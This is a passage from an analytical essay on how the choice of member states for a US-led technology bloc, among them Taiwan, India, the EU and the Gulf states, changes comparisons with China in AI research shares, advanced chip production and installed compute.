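Taiwan is still not an official member of Pax Silica, though it has embraced the initiative's principles, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*. Bits&Chips presumes that China's claim to the island keeps it from joining officially. Canada remains an observer. Saudi Arabia had held only first talks in January and is not among the later signatories. It already had a large AI deal of its own with Washington at the time of those talks, according to Gulf News' *Major move*.

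"Signed Pax Silica" can also refer to several different texts. ITIF counts 35 countries backing a separate AI Opportunity Statement on expanding access to AI. Estonia became an observer in June and signed what the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) calls the Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, but not the founding declaration. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that Bahrain signed a joint statement at the same summit. A careless count could include both countries.

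The San Francisco Declaration is the newest text and has the shortest list. The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed it on 15 November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories are the same ten states that had signed the founding declaration by the end of February. Neither the EU nor any of its members signed, not even the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

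V-Dem classifies seven of the 26 signatories of the founding declaration as autocracies. The proportion is higher among the San Francisco ten, where India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE are autocracies and only Australia, Japan and South Korea are liberal democracies. Both lists consist of governments willing to work with Washington on supply chains, and neither makes a good "democratic bloc".

It is also unclear how much a signature commits a government to. The San Francisco text proposes five working groups but leaves their implementation open, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that money the government had appropriated or spent. Under this rule, Paraguay's signature counts the same as Japan's,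 though the two countries could contribute very different things to the bloc.

### Export-control tiers

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how far the US trusted them with advanced AI chips. Companies in 18 favoured countries could buy the chips almost without limit, provided that their headquarters were also in a favoured country. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country could import roughly 50,000 over three years unless it obtained special permission. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before most of it would have taken effect.

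The favoured countries were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. V-Dem's 2026 report classes sixteen as liberal democracies and places the other two, Britain and Canada, close to the threshold. The list was meant to stop chips from being diverted to China, but it matches the set of liberal democracies more closely than either Pax Silica text does.

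It is also the only official American list discussed here that includes Taiwan. India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states were in the middle tier. So were 17 EU members, including Poland, a NATO ally, and the European Commission protested. A limit that applied to Poland but not Germany would have been awkward to enforce, because goods move freely within the EU's single market. The split also complicates bloc comparisons, because most statistics on "the EU" cover all 27 members.

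The American government's idea of a trusted partner changed a good deal between this list and Pax Silica, which launched less than a year later. Of the 25 states that have signed Pax Silica's founding declaration alongside the United States, 15 had been in the middle tier. Eight of the 18 favoured countries, including France, Canada and Taiwan, have not signed it themselves. An author who defines the bloc by official US policy therefore has to specify the year.

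The diffusion rule was a judgement about which countries could safely receive chips. It is a reasonable guide to where American companies might build data centres, but a poor guide to which countries contribute to the bloc. Israel, which designs chips, was in the middle tier, while New Zealand, which has a far smaller chip industry, was in the top tier.

### A place in the supply chain

The last rule is based on what a country makes, regardless of its government or treaties. MEXC reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, has called it a "coalition of capabilities", which countries join on the strength of their industries and companies. The Netherlands has ASML. The Gulf states offer energy and long-term finance, which Gulf News' *Pax Silica* (2026) says American policymakers regard as critical for data centres. The same article describes India as a large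 alternative manufacturing base. Panama also fits this rule, because the State Department plans to test a system there for verifying shipments.

Taiwan, with its chip factories, qualifies more clearly than anyone, so this rule corrects the worst result of the treaty and declaration rules.

However, a rule that admits states for making what others need would, by itself, also admit China, which easily qualifies on its raw materials alone. The rule works only after a political test has excluded China.

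A rule that counts every state with a useful role in the AI supply chain has no natural cut-off. Liu and Turobov's supply chain includes even Switzerland and Vietnam, and an author could find something useful in most countries. A stricter rule counts only states that the others could not replace within a few years. Taiwan qualifies through its chip production and the Netherlands through its lithography. The Gulf states probably don't qualify through their money and energy, because other countries have both, even if the Gulf can provide them faster.

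Selecting states for their strength in chips and then adding up that strength guarantees a large total. A list based on regime type or treaties at least does not depend on the quantity being measured.

### The disputed states against the rules

The grid applies the strict form of each rule, except for the democracy test, where it shows both versions. The Pax Silica column refers to the founding declaration. The last column is partly a judgement, and "arguable" marks states with a real role in the supply chain that other states might be able to fill.

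| State | Liberal democracy | Any democracy | US defence treaty | Pax Silica | Top export tier, 2025 | Hard to replace in the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes: advanced chips |
| EU | 17 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 23 of 27 | Yes as a body; 7 of 27 separately | 10 of 27 | Yes: lithography |
| Israel | No, but within the margin of error | Yes | No | Yes | No | Arguable: chip design |
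| Singapore | No | No | No | Yes | No | Arguable: chip plants |
| India | No | No | No | Yes | No | Arguable: engineers |
| UAE, Qatar | No | No | No | Yes | No | No: energy and capital |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No | No | No | No: energy and capital |

No disputed state passes all of the tests, and Saudi Arabia passes none. The EU comes closest, but only when counted as a single body. Of its members, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden are liberal democracies with a NATO commitment, a signature of their own and a place in the top tier. Outside the EU, Australia, Japan, Norway and South Korea meet the same criteria. The United States does not meet them all, because V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy.

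Taiwan meets every rule based on a state's characteristics or what it produces. It fails only the two that require a formal agreement with other governments, which China's claim to the island makes hard to obtain. An author who excludes Taiwan is defining the bloc by diplomatic status and should say so, because the exclusion also removes much of the bloc's chip production.

India's row matches those of the UAE and Qatar except, arguably, in the last column. None of these rules, applied strictly, produces Doshi's list, which includes India but leaves out the Gulf states and Singapore. Population, rivalry with China or a different democracy index could each justify that choice, but an author who relies on one of them is using it as the membership rule and needs to state it and apply it to the other candidates too.

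## When does adding or removing a state change the result?

On an *additive measure*, such as electricity generated, a bloc's total is the sum of its members' amounts. Adding a state that neither side had counted raises the bloc's margin over China's side by that state's amount, so it changes who leads only if the amount is larger than the bloc's deficit. If the bloc trails by 5 units, adding a state with 6 puts it ahead, but adding a state with 4 does not. Moving a state from China's side to the bloc changes the margin by twice the state's amount, because one side loses what the other gains. Moving a state with 3 units would therefore be enough to overcome a deficit of 5.

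Whether adding or removing a state changes the result therefore depends on the size of the gap between the bloc and China as much as on the state's own strength. In ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker, which counts research papers, that gap varies between fields of AI and from one year to the next.

### A paper count that adds up

The tracker takes the 10 percent most cited papers in a field over five years and calculates each country's share. Under ASPI's *Methodology*, each author of a five-author paper earns their country a fifth of the credit, and an author who works for institutions in two countries earns each country a tenth. The shares of all countries add up to 100 percent, and a bloc's share is the sum of its members' shares.

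Many paper counts can't be added across countries without counting some papers more than once. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, credits a robotics article to every country with at least one author on it. For 2019 to 2024 it lists 64,020 articles for China, 37,957 for the United States, 16,996 for Japan and 12,564 for Germany. The last three numbers add up to about 3,500 more than China's. But an article with an American and a Japanese author is in both countries' totals, so if about 3,500 articles, 5 percent of the sum, were shared by two of the three countries, the lead would disappear.

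ASPI's *AUKUS RELEVANT TECHNOLOGIES* adds up the shares of the United States, Britain and Australia in 23 technologies, using papers from 2018 to 2022. China led in 19 of them when ASPI compared single countries, and in 15 when it counted AUKUS as one entry.

Advanced robotics was one of the fields in which adding Britain and Australia to the United States moved the lead from China to the bloc. China had 27.9 percent of the most cited papers, the United States 24.6 percent and AUKUS 33.0 percent. Britain and Australia together contributed 8.4 points, so the larger contributor must have added at least 4.2, enough by itself to close the 3.3-point gap between the United States and China. Four countries behind the two leaders each had more than 3.3 percent, so adding any one of them to the United States would have put the bloc ahead.

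Machine learning was much harder to overturn. China had 33.2 percent and the United States 17.9, and AUKUS, with 24.5, was still 8.7 points behind. The six other countries in the top ten had 4.9, 3.3, 2.8, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.0 percent. The first three are probably India, South Korea and Germany, judging by the order in the next edition. Suppose an author adds them by size:

- India brings the bloc to 29.4 percent.
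- South Korea brings it to 32.7.
- Germany brings it to 35.5, which passes China.

Suppose the author doubts that India belongs and starts with South Korea. South Korea, Germany and one of the countries with 2.5 percent bring the bloc to 33.1 percent, a tenth of a point short. Whichever country comes next changes the result, even the one with 2.0 percent.

### Machine learning a year later

The next edition, for 2019 to 2023, is the latest for which ASPI publicly lists machine-learning shares by country. China's share had risen to 36.5 percent and the United States' had fallen to 15.4 percent. India followed with 5.4 percent, then Britain (3.6), South Korea (3.2), Germany (2.6), Australia (2.5), Iran and Canada (2.3 each) and Italy (2.1). The table leaves out Iran and adds the other seven countries' shares to the United States' share in two different orders.

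| Step | Largest partner first | Bloc's share | Treaty allies first | Bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | United States | 15.4% | United States | 15.4% |
| 1 | India | 20.8% | Britain | 19.0% |
| 2 | Britain | 24.4% | Australia | 21.5% |
| 3 | South Korea | 27.6% | Canada | 23.8% |
| 4 | Germany | 30.2% | South Korea | 27.0% |
| 5 | Australia | 32.7% | Germany | 29.6% |
| 6 | Canada | 35.0% | Italy | 31.7% |
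| 7 | Italy | 37.1% | India | 37.1% |

In either order, the bloc passes China only when the last state is added, and then by 0.6 points. All seven states are necessary for this result. Italy appears decisive in the first order and India in the second only because each is added last.

Counting Iran with China would also put the bloc behind, by 1.7 points, with China's side at 38.8 percent. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by ASPI researchers in The Strategist, counts Iran among China's strategic partners.

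These lists include only countries in the top ten. The remaining 24 percent is split among other countries, including Japan, France and Taiwan, none of which has more than 2.1 percent. Adding several of them could bring a bloc's total above China's without Italy, or without India.

China's gain of 3.3 points from one edition to the next looks too large to be entirely real. The two five-year periods share four years, so if each year had the same number of papers, China's share would have to be about 16 points higher in 2023 than in 2018 to produce that gain. Wong Leung, Robin and Cave (2024), in *ASPI’s two-decade Critical Technology Tracker*, explain that this edition used improved search terms, which probably account for part of the jump. They also found that AUKUS now trailed China in advanced robotics, where it had led by 5 points in the previous edition, and that adding Japan and South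 Korea helped narrow the gap.

### Going through every list

A build-up adds states in one order, which its author chooses. The alternative is to calculate the margin for every possible list. Each disputed state is either in the bloc or out of it, so each one doubles the number of lists. Taiwan, India, the EU (counted here as one state), the UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Israel give 256 lists. A spreadsheet can handle all of them, or the 6,561 that result if each state can also be counted on China's side.

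Two results are worth reporting: the share of lists in which the bloc leads, and how often each state is *pivotal*, meaning that its membership changes which side is ahead. For example, 128 lists can be made from the seven states other than India. India's Banzhaf index is the share of these lists in which the bloc trails without India and leads once India is added.

The index comes from the study of voting. The American lawyer John Banzhaf used it in 1965 to criticise weighted voting on bodies such as the Nassau County board in New York. The board's six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a majority took 58. Any two of the three members with the most votes could form a majority, and no group with fewer than two of them could, so the member with 21 votes could never change an outcome.

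Comparing the 256 lists requires figures for smaller states, which ASPI's top ten for highly cited papers does not include. The calculation therefore uses ASPI's list of 28 countries by their share of *all* machine-learning papers from 2019 to 2023. China had 32.0 percent, 3.6 points more than the 28.4 percent for a core of the United States, South Korea, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia. The nine EU members on the list had 11.9 percent together, India 6.3, Taiwan 1.5, Saudi Arabia 1.1 and Singapore 0.8. The calculation counts Israel, the UAE and Qatar as zero because each falls below the list's cut-off of about 0.5 percent.

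The bloc leads in 192 of the 256 lists, or 75 percent. It trails only in the 64 lists that leave out both India and the EU. Giving Israel, the UAE and Qatar the full 0.5 each would put the bloc ahead in at most nine of those 64.

The table shows how often each state is pivotal, first with that core and then with South Korea left out of it, as in CSET's Quad study. Without South Korea, the deficit grows to 7.5 points and the bloc leads in 168 lists.

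| Disputed state | Share of papers | Pivotal, South Korea in the core | Pivotal, South Korea left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 11.9% | 64 of 128 | 88 of 128 |
| India | 6.3% | 64 of 128 | 40 of 128 |
| Taiwan | 1.5% | 0 of 128 | 24 of 128 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.1% | 0 of 128 | 8 of 128 |
| Singapore | 0.8% | 0 of 128 | 8 of 128 |
| Israel, UAE, Qatar | under about 0.5% each | 0 of 128 | 0 of 128 |

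A state's share of papers is an additive measure, so it stays the same whichever other states are in the bloc, but the state's power to tip the result depends on them. With South Korea in the core, either India or the EU is enough alone, so India is pivotal as often as the EU despite having about half as many papers, and Taiwan is never pivotal. With South Korea out, India falls just short on its own and needs help from a smaller state, so Taiwan, with a share of only 1.5 percent, decides the result for 24 lists. Taiwan's importance to the bloc's research therefore depends on which other states are counted.

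The 75 percent figure gives all 256 lists equal weight, so it is not a probability. Some of the lists are silly, such as one that adds Qatar and Saudi Arabia but neither India nor the EU, and they count as much as the lists people actually use. Lists that follow from a rule are a better test. Counting all democracies, US treaty allies or the top tier of the 2025 export rule would bring in all or most of the EU's papers. Counting Pax Silica signatories would bring in India, which is enough on its own to put the bloc ahead. The bloc leads under each of these rules, so on this measure its lead is safer than 75 percent suggests.

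The bloc's lead in highly cited papers depends much more on which countries are counted. Keeping AUKUS in the bloc and including or excluding each of the six other top-ten countries gives 64 possible lists. The bloc led in 32 of them in the 2018–2022 data, but in only five in the 2019–2023 data, and four of those five include Iran.

### How other fields handle the same problem

Statisticians have long had to deal with country rankings that depend on their authors' choices. The standard guide is a 2008 handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) on composite indicators, which combine many measures into one score, as Rhodium's scores from 0 to 4 do. The handbook advises authors to recalculate a ranking with different weights, with different ways of filling in missing data and with individual indicators left out, then to publish how far each country's position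 moves. It also recommends working out which of these choices moves countries most. The Banzhaf count does much the same for the choice of member states.

A closer parallel comes from psychology, where Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed *multiverse analysis* in 2016. Researchers run the same test on every version of a dataset that they could reasonably have prepared, and report all the results. A finding that appears in only a few versions depends on how the researchers prepared the data. Steegen and colleagues included only reasonable versions, which is a good reason to apply a membership rule before counting lists.

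Under either practice, an author whose result holds on only a few lists of states has to defend those lists in particular, though neither practice establishes which list is correct.

### When the scarcest input sets the limit

When members have to combine their resources, a state's contribution depends on which other states are counted. Suppose that every AI chip needs one logic die and one stack of memory. The bloc's core can make 2 dies and 3 stacks a year, enough for 2 chips. State T makes 8 dies and no memory. State K makes 6 stacks and no dies. China makes 5 chips.

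| Bloc | Dies | Memory stacks | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Core and T | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Core and K | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Core, T and K | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Adding state T to the bloc raises its output by one chip if state K is absent and by seven if K is present. Adding K raises output by six chips if T is present and by none otherwise. Neither state on its own puts the bloc ahead of China, but with both, the bloc produces nearly twice as much as China. Someone who tested only one state at a time would conclude that K contributes nothing and T very little.

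The margin rule still works here, but only if the author recalculates the bloc's output for each list. Comparing a state's amount with the deficit is no longer enough. Going through every list works for both kinds of measure. The build-up is less reliable, because the order in which states are added now affects how much each state appears to add as well as which one appears to change the result.

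### ASPI's 2026 update

The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026) reports that China now leads in 69 of 74 technologies, based on data for 2021 to 2025. China's three newest leads include natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, where the United States previously had a narrow lead.

Machine learning and advanced robotics have moved into ASPI's highest category of "monopoly risk". A field gets this rating if the leading country publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as its nearest rival and has at least eight of the ten best institutions. If China leads a field with this rating, the United States has less than a third of China's share of that research, so its partners must supply more than two-thirds of China's share for the bloc to pull ahead.

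The Strategist also reports that China's share has risen in all 74 technologies, so its machine learning share is presumably above the earlier 36.5 percent. The partners would then need more than 24.3 percent for the bloc to lead, but the seven in the build-up table had only 21.7 percent. Unless their shares have grown, the bloc now trails China even with all seven, and it would need to add Japan, France and other states from outside the old top ten.

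The change is even greater in robotics. On the 2018–2022 figures, adding any one of four countries to the United States could have overturned China's lead. To overturn it on the newest figures, the partners together would need more than twice what the United States has.

India ranks second, ahead of the United States, in 16 of the 69 technologies that China leads. Wong Leung and colleagues reported that it was second in seven of the 64 technologies that ASPI tracked in August 2024. In the 16 technologies, a bloc without India leaves out the largest research producer after China. Ranking second does not make India pivotal, because rank does not measure the gap with China. A country can be well ahead of third place and still be far too small to close that gap.

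If the EU is treated as one country, it leads in three technologies. A few months earlier it led in four, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). One of the four was small satellites, which the same article says China led. Both are true because China was ahead of every individual country but behind the 27 EU members combined. Wong Leung and colleagues note that merging the EU can also change the monopoly rating, since a larger runner-up makes the leader's advantage look smaller.

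### Fields where no list is enough

ASPI found that in some of the 23 technologies in its AUKUS snapshot, "no aggregation of countries exceeds [China's] share". Once a country has more than half of the papers, no group of other countries can have a larger share, so adding or removing states doesn't change who leads. In the 2018–2022 data, China had 73.3 percent of the papers in detecting and tracking hypersonic weapons, 58.5 percent in coatings and 56.9 percent in autonomous underwater vehicles.

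China's highest share in any AI field in the snapshot was 36.6 percent, in AI algorithms and hardware accelerators. When China's share is below 50 percent, some group of other states always has a larger combined share, though that group may have to include most of the world. The claim that democracies lead "when added up" therefore needs to specify which states are counted. Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues (2023) make that claim for "many technology areas" in *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* and mention the EU, the Quad and AUKUS as example groupings, which have very different totals.

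Readers can test some groups of states themselves. The tracker's website has offered ready-made groups such as the EU, the Quad, NATO and China with Russia. ASPI now lists user-defined groups among its premium features.

### What a count of papers leaves out

ASPI also publishes a second measure, on which the United States leads China in machine learning without any partners. A country has an *H-index* of 200 if 200 of its papers have at least 200 citations each. For 2019 to 2023 the American H-index was 248 and China's was 235, although China had more than twice America's share of the most cited tenth of papers. Gaida and colleagues say that the race is too close to call where the two measures disagree about the leader. That is hard to reconcile with a gap of 21 percentage points in shares of the most cited tenth. The figures more naturally suggest that China produces far more good papers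 and the United States slightly more of the very best. The effect of adding partners is harder to test with the H-index, because members' scores can't simply be added together. A bloc's H-index can be anywhere from its strongest member's to the sum of all its members', and calculating it requires citation counts for the individual papers.

Both measures miss unpublished research. Gaida and colleagues cannot estimate the volume or quality of classified work, and Wong Leung and colleagues suspect that some American defence research moved into classified or commercially confidential laboratories after its published output peaked. This could make the United States look weaker than it is, although China can keep its work secret too. The measures probably miss a lot of AI research, because the companies that train the strongest models have commercial reasons not to publish their methods.

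Citation counts are biased. Researchers tend to cite colleagues from their own country, which favours countries that publish a lot. In the first edition, 98.7 percent of the papers were in English. The tracker credits a paper to the place where its authors work, and about a fifth of China's high-impact papers came from researchers with postgraduate training in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). According to the 2025 article in The Strategist, the United States still employs more of the most cited researchers than any other country.

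The most serious problem for comparisons of AI strength is that research and production can be only weakly related. China had 48.5 percent of high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines, yet Gaida and colleagues cite reports of reliability problems with the jet engines it makes. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, but it ranked only ninth in high-impact research on designing and making them in the 2018–2022 data, and seventh a year later. Dropping Taiwan from the bloc would therefore barely change a comparison based on ASPI's research shares.

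## What happens if Taiwan is left out or counted with China?

Taiwan hardly matters in a count of research papers, but in chip production no other disputed state matters as much. An author can leave it out on formal grounds, since it has no defence treaty with the United States and has not signed Pax Silica. Its chips then vanish from the spreadsheet, while in reality Nvidia goes on receiving them. A total without Taiwan describes a real situation only if something has happened to the island, and the result depends heavily on what. Three cases need separate sums:

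- Taiwan is in the bloc. Its plants keep their foreign machines, chemicals and engineers, and go on selling to American chip designers.
- A war or blockade stops Taiwan's output for everyone. After a blockade the plants could restart once ships return. After a war there might be little to restart.
- Beijing controls the plants. How much China gains then depends on how well they run without foreign tools, materials and engineers.

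*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a RAND study by Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), likewise treats peaceful and contested unification separately. In its tabletop exercise, US officials and people from industries that use chips generally found no good short-term answers to a disruption in chip supply. China would be much more likely to gain working plants through a peaceful takeover than through a contested one.

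### How much of the leading edge is in Taiwan?

Taiwan makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Bloomberg Economics figures in Insurance Journal (2026). Many articles still give 92 percent. ITIF (2025) repeats that number from a 2023 paper of the US International Trade Commission, and an earlier blockade study by Rhodium Group applies it to logic chips below 10 nanometres. (Chip makers name each generation of their process in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer.)

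The two figures differ partly because production has moved. The 92 percent figure is paired with an American share of zero in 2022, and TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona. The rest of the gap is probably because "most advanced" has no fixed definition.

Figures for packaging capacity are usually given by company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes TSMC as essentially controlling the capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process that most AI chips use. PolicyRisk's *Taiwan* places 88 percent of that capacity in Taiwan. That figure is rough, and some of the calculations below depend on it.

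### The bloc's capacity in each case

Goujon and colleagues estimate that TSMC's working capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's main contract chip maker. This section sets Chinese capacity at 1 and TSMC's at 11, and counts all of TSMC's as Taiwanese. This slightly overstates Taiwan's capacity, because the 11 includes TSMC's production in Arizona. It includes nothing from TSMC's working plant in Japan, which makes older types of chip.

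If those 11 units are 62 percent of the world total, the rest of the world has about 7. China has 1 of these, which leaves about 6 for Samsung, Intel, and TSMC's plants abroad. If the 11 units are 92 percent, the rest of the world has only about 1. That unit belongs to the bloc, because the 92 percent figure predates most of China's 7-nanometre production.

| Case | China | Bloc, if Taiwan has 62% | Bloc, if Taiwan has 92% |
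|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan in the bloc | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| Output lost to everyone | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Beijing runs the plants at half their rate | 6.5 | 6 | 1 |
| Beijing runs them at the full rate | 12 | 6 | 1 |

Without Taiwan, the bloc either leads China six to one in advanced chips or is level with it, depending on which published figure for Taiwan's share is used. Anyone who stresses Taiwan's importance by saying it makes over 90 percent of advanced chips also concedes that the bloc has no lead in them without it. The 62 percent figure is the better guide to today's factories.

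With the newer share, losing Taiwan's output would cut the bloc's lead over China from 16 units to 5. If China gained all of that output, it would lead by 6 units. China would match the bloc if it kept Taiwan's plants running at about 45 percent of their present rate.

The bloc's 6 units are less secure than they look because much of that capacity belongs to Samsung and is in South Korea. In Bloomberg's war scenario, South Korea loses 23 percent of its GDP, more than twice the share China loses. The bloc's capacity will grow, though, as TSMC expands in the United States. Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy* puts TSMC's investment there at more than $250 billion. *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars* (2026), a website on the industry, reports that output in Arizona should rise by 80 percent in 2026, with 2-nanometre production to follow by 2028. But TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips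 in Taiwan in late 2025, so without Taiwan the bloc would still lack the newest process for some years.

The bloc also cannot simply move production of its AI chips to the remaining plants. Those plants' lines are busy making processors for phones, computers and servers, and a chip designed for TSMC's process has to be redesigned before Samsung or Intel can make it, which can take a year or more.

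### Could Beijing keep the plants running?

Goujon and colleagues find that SMIC and the Chinese memory makers depend heavily on tools that companies in the bloc build and maintain. If those companies withheld servicing and spare parts, the machines would degrade and eventually fail. Taiwan's plants would face a worse version of the same problem, since they use lithography machines of a kind that SMIC has never been able to buy. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that every wafer needs, and chip design software also come from the bloc.

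Chinese suppliers could fill some of the gap. Naura, the largest of them, makes nearly every type of chipmaking tool except lithography, which would be the hardest to replace. Foreign firms still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market for tools. The engineers might leave or refuse to work, and someone might disable the machines before a takeover. The full rate in the table is therefore an upper limit. More plausibly, the plants would run on stored materials and parts and then decline, though nobody can say with confidence whether the decline would start within weeks or after a couple of years.

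War would probably also reduce China's own 1 unit, because the same toolmakers service SMIC and would be unlikely to continue during an invasion.

### Logic without packaging, packaging without memory

Dies made in Arizona still have to be packaged into AI chips, so packaging limits the bloc more tightly than logic does. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists the computing power that five chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025: Nvidia 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. The four American companies shipped about 4.4 million in total. If only the 12 percent of packaging outside Taiwan remained, and output fell in proportion, they could ship about 530,000 a quarter.

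That is an eighth of the bloc's output with Taiwan included, but still four times what Huawei ships. The lead would disappear only if less than about 3 percent of the packaging were outside Taiwan, so even a fairly large error in PolicyRisk's figure would leave the bloc ahead.

If Beijing took over Taiwan's plants, it would have dies and packaging but hardly any of the fast stacked memory used in AI chips. That memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung, whose combined market share Goujon and colleagues put at roughly 85 percent, and from the American company Micron, which has the rest. The United States already bans sales of this memory to China. The bloc would have the memory but very little packaging. The two halves would be on opposite sides, and neither would be worth much alone, as in the earlier example of states T and K.

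China could escape this memory constraint if its own memory maker, CXMT, succeeded. CXMT aimed to mass-produce an older generation of the stacked memory in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues call its ability to deliver unproven. Logic dies would be easier to supply. Even without Taiwan, the researchers expect China to make enough dies for 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027 if yields are poor, and for more than 6 million if yields are good and half of China's 7-nanometre capacity goes to AI.

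### Why the loss hardly shows at first

All of this concerns the supply of new chips. If Taiwan's plants stopped, the stock of installed compute would not immediately change. As Eric Breckenfeld of the US Semiconductor Industry Association put it in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, "you only have the chips you already have". Few of the world's AI chips are in Taiwan, and the United States leads in compute located within its borders, even without its partners.

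The trouble is that those chips are new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of that year add up to 4.5 million, more than a fifth of the total bought.

A simple projection of how the effect builds over time starts with today's world compute stock set at 100, with 90 for the bloc (every country except China) and 10 for China. With Taiwan in the bloc, the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the shares stay the same. About 85 percent of the new compute passes through Taiwan, 12 percent comes from the bloc's plants elsewhere and 3 percent comes from China's own plants. These percentages combine the packaging figure with Huawei's share of shipments. In the last column, all of Taiwan's output goes to China's side.

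| Installed compute, bloc : China | Taiwan in the bloc | Output lost to everyone | Beijing runs the plants at the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 : 10 | 90 : 10 | 90 : 10 |
| After 1 year | 225 : 25 | 108 : 15 | 108 : 142 |
| After 2 years | 563 : 63 | 153 : 26 | 153 : 472 |
| After 3 years | 1,406 : 156 | 266 : 54 | 266 : 1,297 |

If Taiwan's output is lost to everyone, the bloc keeps its lead over China, though the ratio falls from nine to one to about five to one over three years. The bloc has less than half the compute it would otherwise have had by the end of the first year, and less than a fifth by the end of the third. China's loss is proportionally smaller but still large, because most of the compute it has added came from abroad. The table may overstate China's loss, since China's share of new chips has been falling and the count leaves out chip makers other than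 Huawei.

The last column shows China ahead within a year, but this assumes that everything goes right for Beijing, including memory supply, and that captured plants keep expanding as fast as TSMC does now. If the plants only maintained today's rate of production, China would pass the bloc during the second year instead. An author who counts Taiwan with China and looks only at installed compute would see nothing unusual in the first month's figures.

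A temporary blockade would do less damage. Assuming the same growth, six months without Taiwan's output would hold back new compute equal to about half the initial stock, and the plants could begin to make up for it afterwards.

Counting in H100-equivalents probably makes the loss look too small. Epoch AI finds that total compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Without that year's new chips, the world would have 38 percent of its current compute but only 22 percent of its current capacity to run agents. Chips wearing out makes little difference over such periods. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* ignores retirements because AI hardware lasts several years and the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock.

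### Why a Taiwan shock hurts China too

China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, according to an October 2026 Epoch AI report by Daniel Carey. Carey traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and models a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of the supply chains.

Such tables matter because most companies buy chips inside other products without noticing. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 percent of its costs on chips and 10 percent on electronic control units, whose makers spend 20 percent of their costs on chips. The carmaker's exposure is 2 percent plus 20 percent of 10 percent, or 4 percent in all. Models of this kind add up *A* + *A*² + *A*³ and so on, where *A* is the table of direct purchases and each further term covers one more step along the supply chain. Many tables group chips with computers and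 other electronics, which makes the results less precise. The OECD paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* uses newer tables that list chips separately.

China's exposure is high largely because it builds so much of the world's electronics. World Trade Atlas' *The Hardware Behind AI Has Several Centers* (2026) presents trade data showing that China imported $199.8 billion of integrated circuits in 2024, against $39.0 billion for the United States. China bought $48 billion from the group of economies that includes Taiwan, more than four times the $11 billion the United States bought. Vision of Humanity reports that China receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports, though that figure may count Hong Kong as part of China.

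Estimates of lost output also show China losing more than the United States. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China loses 11 percent of GDP and the United States 6.6 percent. A 2022 report for the American chip industry, which Finviz relays from the New York Times, estimates that a blockade would cost China 16 percent and the United States 11 percent. China's loss is about one and a half times America's in both, well short of 2.7 times. But these estimates measure more than exposure to chips, and Bloomberg's models include trade barriers and turmoil in financial markets. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan* explains that Bloomberg's 2024 version used trade data for 2018, which was long before the AI boom.

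For AI, the United States probably depends on Taiwan more than China does. As of January 2026, 94 percent of American imports of graphics processors came from Taiwan, according to Chmura, an economics consultancy. Huawei's chips come from plants in mainland China. Many of America's AI chips also arrive inside finished servers, which customs officers record as computers, so the $11 billion figure for integrated circuits doesn't include them. The Lowy Institute notes that Taiwan now exports more to the United States than to China in dollar terms.

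A Taiwan shock could therefore harm China's economy more than America's, while harming America's AI industry more than China's. The figure of 2.7 does not measure which side would come out ahead in AI. Martin and colleagues see a possible asymmetric advantage for China. That is compatible with Carey's result, because a government may accept the larger economic loss if it expects to gain the plants, or at least to deny them to its rival. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* proposes that Washington use its dependence on Taiwan to make the business case for stability, both at home and to Beijing.

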